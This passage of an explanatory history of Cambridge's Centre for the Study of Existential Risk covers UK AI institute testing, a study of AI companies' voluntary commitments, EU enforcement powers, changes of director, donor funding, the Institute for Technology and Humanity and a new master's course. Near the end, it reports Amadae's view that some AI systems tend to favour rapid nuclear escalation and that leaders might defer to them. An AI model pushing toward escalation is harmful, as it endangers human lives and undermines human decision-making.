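Testing made the most visible progress. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported in February that the Taskforce had become the new institute, had taken on 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. It was examining whether models could help attackers or act dangerously on their own, how they might affect society, and whether their safeguards were weak. By then, Krueger had returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had evaluated more than 30 models by the time it published its first trends report, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

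At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British government also announced grants for outside researchers working on protecting society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. The centre announced that Shahar Avin, one of its researchers, would join the institute on secondment to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors. The funding was close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh had requested, but many other people had wanted it too, and there is no evidence that his comment led to it.

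Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the American government, most of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

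Wang and colleagues allowed only yes or no, which avoided the rapid review's trouble with "maybe". OpenAI's higher mark doesn't mean that it had improved since Bletchley, because the two groups asked different questions. Neither study gave credit to a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose this. The six companies with the highest scores in the later study were the same six that the rapid review had graded, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's group had probably been looking at the industry's better performers. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, since many were vague and nobody had set up a system to monitor them.

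In his article, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed both President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's planned AI Act. The American government later rescinded the order, but the European Commission gained legal powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

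That is much closer to the regulator he wanted than anything agreed at Bletchley, where a company graded F risked only bad publicity. The powers apply only in the European market, so they don't create the international standards he hoped would come out of Seoul. But they lend some support to Bunz's prediction, because a company that sells the same model in London and Paris now has to satisfy the Commission, whatever British ministers decide.

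## Why did the centre appoint a historian and join a new institute?

CSER changed its leadership and its place in the university while its AI researchers were signing letters and grading companies. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023. That November, CSER joined two other Cambridge centres in the new Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). Connelly left after about a year and a half, but the institute still exists in 2026, and CSER now has its own master's course.

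### A historian of failed forecasts and official secrets

CSER (2023) announced Connelly's appointment on 15 May, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared. It had advertised the director's job in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the search did not begin as a response to generative AI. CSER emphasized that Connelly had led research across several disciplines and worked with governments, and its announcement didn't mention AI.

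From 2009 to 2013 he directed the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He then led History Lab, a project that uses data science to study state secrecy, especially about intelligence, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. He had also consulted for the US Department of Homeland Security, on a team that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure. Rees expected this mixture of history and policy work to give "a major stimulus to CSER's wide-ranging work".

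The centre studies events with no precedent, such as human extinction, so it cannot use past cases to work out how often they happen. But people have predicted catastrophes for centuries, and a historian can check who made each prediction, what evidence they had, what governments did about it and whether it came true.

Connelly had done this for overpopulation in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". CSER pointed out that experts were warning of famines when the book came out, and that fertility had since fallen and even China had abandoned its one-child policy. The example is uncomfortable for people who study existential risk because it shows that respected experts can be confident and wrong about a global threat, and that governments that believe them can restrict people's lives for decades. Simon Beard and his colleagues at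 CSER had already found a related fault in their own field's estimates of the chance of extinction.

Failed predictions can mislead too. Some warnings look foolish afterwards because people heeded them and prevented the disaster. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction in the archives is either wrong or still open. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from history about how experts and institutions go wrong, but much less about how likely extinction is.

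Connelly's other main subject was secrecy. In *The Declassification Engine* (February 2023), he argued that nobody should trust the American system of official secrecy to protect truly dangerous information. "Secrecy itself is a risk," he said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. He thought people working on AI should learn from the early days of nuclear weapons, but governments still keep much of that history secret.

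Secrecy also makes risks harder to estimate. People estimating the likelihood of nuclear war have to look at accidents and false alarms, and will underestimate the danger if armed forces have hidden some of them. Outsiders who study AI companies have a similar problem, because Ó hÉigeartaigh's group could grade only what the six companies had published. The university reported that a recent conversation between Connelly and a senior figure at OpenAI suggested that leading people in AI shared his concerns, but one private conversation with an unnamed person is weak evidence for that.

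Connelly was considering a project that would use machine learning to build and search a database of declassified documents. He wanted to test the "mosaic theory", the idea that millions of tiny pieces of information can add up to a bigger picture. If the theory is right, historians could learn about secret programmes from papers that look harmless individually. Someone looking for a weapon design could do the same, which would give officials a reason to release fewer documents. Researchers who study engineered pathogens face a similar choice about what to publish.

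He was also planning a history of the end of the world, and the university reported that this book had helped bring him to Cambridge. It would cover nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements, whose members want the world to end because they expect a better one afterwards. AI was not one of the four subjects. He described the danger of nuclear war in the most detail, and thought such a war was closer than at any time since the Cold War. He said that even a fairly small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could create soot clouds that lower temperatures and cause a global famine.

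Ó hÉigeartaigh, the interim director, stayed at CSER to concentrate on AI governance and safety. The centre gained a new director with broad interests, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, its most experienced AI specialist, no longer had to run it in the four months before the Bletchley summit.

### The money for the directorship

The Future of Life Institute paid for the five-year post. It published a page about its $1 million grant on 5 July 2023, the month Connelly started, and wrote there that CSER could not have recruited a director "of this caliber" without the institute's support.

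The Future of Life Institute awarded the grant in 2022, before people at CSER signed the pause letter, although the date of that page could suggest that the money arrived afterwards. The institute's *2022 Grants* and *2022 Annual Report* (2023) both list the grant, whereas its *2023 Annual Report* lists none to Cambridge. The grant therefore cannot have been a reward for signing the letter, which the institute published in March 2023, but it could have made the signatories more sympathetic to the institute.

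How much of the grant paid for the directorship is less clear. The institute credits its support "over the last year" with making the post possible, but describes the grant as support for CSER's work in general and gives no breakdown. Spread over five years, $1 million comes to $200,000 a year, which could plausibly cover a professor's salary, pension and taxes.

Most of the money probably came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave the Future of Life Institute a large unconditional donation in 2021. The institute took in only about $10,000 in 2022 and paid the rest of its costs from an endowment. Tallinn, who had provided CSER's seed money, was on the institute's board. People who think that a few technology donors have too much influence over the study of existential risk could reasonably object to this arrangement. However, the new director's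 best-known books criticize expert alarm and official secrecy, so the donors were not funding an obvious ally.

### Three centres in one institute

The university launched ITH on 21 November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit. Its director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher who had led CFI. The institute brought together CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), directed by the computer scientist Anna Korhonen. CHIA's staff mainly develop AI systems, and one of its doctoral students was improving software that lets people with severe motor disabilities type with their eyes. The other two centres mainly study the effects of technology.

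Cave gave a historical reason for the new institute. Earlier waves of technology had raised incomes and allowed more people to live, he said, but the last industrial revolution had also fuelled communism, fascism and colonial expansion, and produced the greenhouse gases now warming the planet. He thought people had become used to fast technological change but found it hard to imagine their political systems collapsing. The university added that change was now faster than ever, citing ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million active users within sixty days.

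He also had a more practical argument, which drew more on the events of 2023. He welcomed the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act, but said both needed to be based on proper research. Legislators who don't understand how AI might work in five or ten years could end up regulating obsolete technology.

These are good reasons to study technology, but they don't explain why Cambridge needed to combine three existing centres. Korhonen came closer to explaining it. Engineers and scientists had dominated the development of AI, and she wanted people trained in the humanities and social sciences to influence it too. CSER and CFI already shared researchers and a programme, so for them the institute mainly added engineers. Money may also have mattered, though the university did not give it as a reason. According to CSER, CFI had started in 2016 with ten years of funding, so by 2023 it needed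 a home that could outlast its original grant.

The merger changed little in the centres' daily research. In its launch notice, the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) described itself as a home where the three centres would "continue work in their respective areas", with an umbrella structure to help them collaborate. CSER kept its name, director and subjects. The new structure gave the centres a shared location and a formal position in the university. The University of Cambridge's 2024 job advertisement *Assistant Professor* lists ITH among the eleven members of the School of Arts and Humanities, along with eight faculties and CRASSH, the research centre that had first hosted CSER.

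The BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* introduced the institute as a new centre for AI and technology, whereas CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) drew attention to the parts of the BBC's article about volcanoes, lessons from Covid-19 and the misuse of generative AI. Volcano research fits slightly awkwardly in an institute for technology, although CSER's is partly about damage to communications systems.

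CSER also reported that on 22 November, the day after the launch, the UK government announced £10 million for work on extreme risks. That was the date of the Autumn Statement, in which the chancellor sets out changes to tax and spending. The *Government Response to the 2023 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* mentions "up to £10 million" over the two financial years from 2024 to 2026 for research on risks to the economy, which is probably the same money. CSER didn't claim that it would receive any of this, and there is no public sign that it did.

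Because the government was cutting other spending, CSER took the £10 million as evidence that ministers thought the research important. The rest of the Autumn Statement makes that less convincing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) announced £500 million for AI computing power, fifty times as much, and did not mention extreme risks.

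### Connelly's departure and his successor

By November 2024 CSER was looking for another director. Connelly, a historian, had come to Cambridge to write about war, plague and climate change. He was going back to Columbia to become its vice dean for AI initiatives and would remain on CSER's advisory board, according to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)*.

CSER offered Connelly's successor much less security. The new post was initially for one year, from January 2025, and the holder could do it part-time or on secondment. CSER wanted to use the year to make the case for a permanent directorship, which would depend on the success of its new master's course. It also expected the director to raise funds and help secure the centre's long-term future in the university. Connelly had served only about a year and a half of a five-year post, and neither CSER nor the Future of Life Institute seems to have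 explained publicly why the remaining support did not cover a longer contract for the next director.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, took over as director in March 2025. She studies nuclear security, cooperation on climate change, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her as director in 2026, so she has stayed beyond the first year. The university does not appear to have announced whether the post is now permanent.

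Like Connelly, Amadae has emphasised nuclear weapons. In May 2026 CSER launched a free textbook and online course about them, which she had developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. She argued in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* that a new arms race was starting while a generation of arms-control experts had died. She also said AI could make nuclear war more likely, because leaders may have only about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch and might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation.

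CSER has also gained a longer-term source of money than a five-year grant. Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and investor, endowed the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk at the centre with a multi-million-dollar gift. He had begun discussing it with Connelly and Rees while Connelly was director, so Connelly's short term had at least one lasting result. An endowment pays for a post from investment returns, so the university need not find a new funder every few years. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". Amadae hoped that other donors would match it.

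### Teaching as a way to survive

When ITH launched, only CFI had degree courses; CSER's course came later. The university planned further master's and doctoral programmes, but its examples were the ethics of technology and human-centred robotics, not existential risk.

| Centre | Degrees when ITH launched in 2023 | Taught and research degrees by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CSER | None | MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience |
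| CFI | MSt in AI Ethics and Society; MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | The same two degrees |
| CHIA | None | MPhil and PhD in Human-Inspired AI |

The 2026 column follows the *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* listing in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory of research organizations. An MPhil at Cambridge is usually a full-time master's degree, and the MSt is a part-time one.

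In September 2024 CSER advertised for two assistant professors to design and teach its MPhil, which it called the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. It planned to admit the first students in October 2025. The advertisement asked for expertise in AI and in a range of other subjects, including biotechnology, food security, asteroids and nuclear diplomacy. Students learn how to assess risks, how policymaking works in practice and how to judge competing proposals for reducing risks. The University of Cambridge also wants them to understand "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in research on global risk.

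The course seems to be established. In *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, an advertisement that closed in February 2026, the University of Cambridge called the course popular and offered another teaching post, initially funded for three years. The advertisement did not give student numbers. CSER also has a doctoral programme with the same name, and the university is accepting applications for both degrees for October 2027.

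A successful course helps CSER because students bring fees and need teachers every year, whereas a research grant ends on a fixed date. It also gives the university a reason to keep the centre even when donors lose interest. Without enough university support, a centre can close, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in April 2024. According to its closing notice, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. That institute was part of a single faculty, while CSER belongs to an institute that is alongside the faculties in its school.

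In September 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still housed its original centres, CSER, CFI and CHIA, and had recently announced new projects on AI for social good and young people's digital wellbeing.
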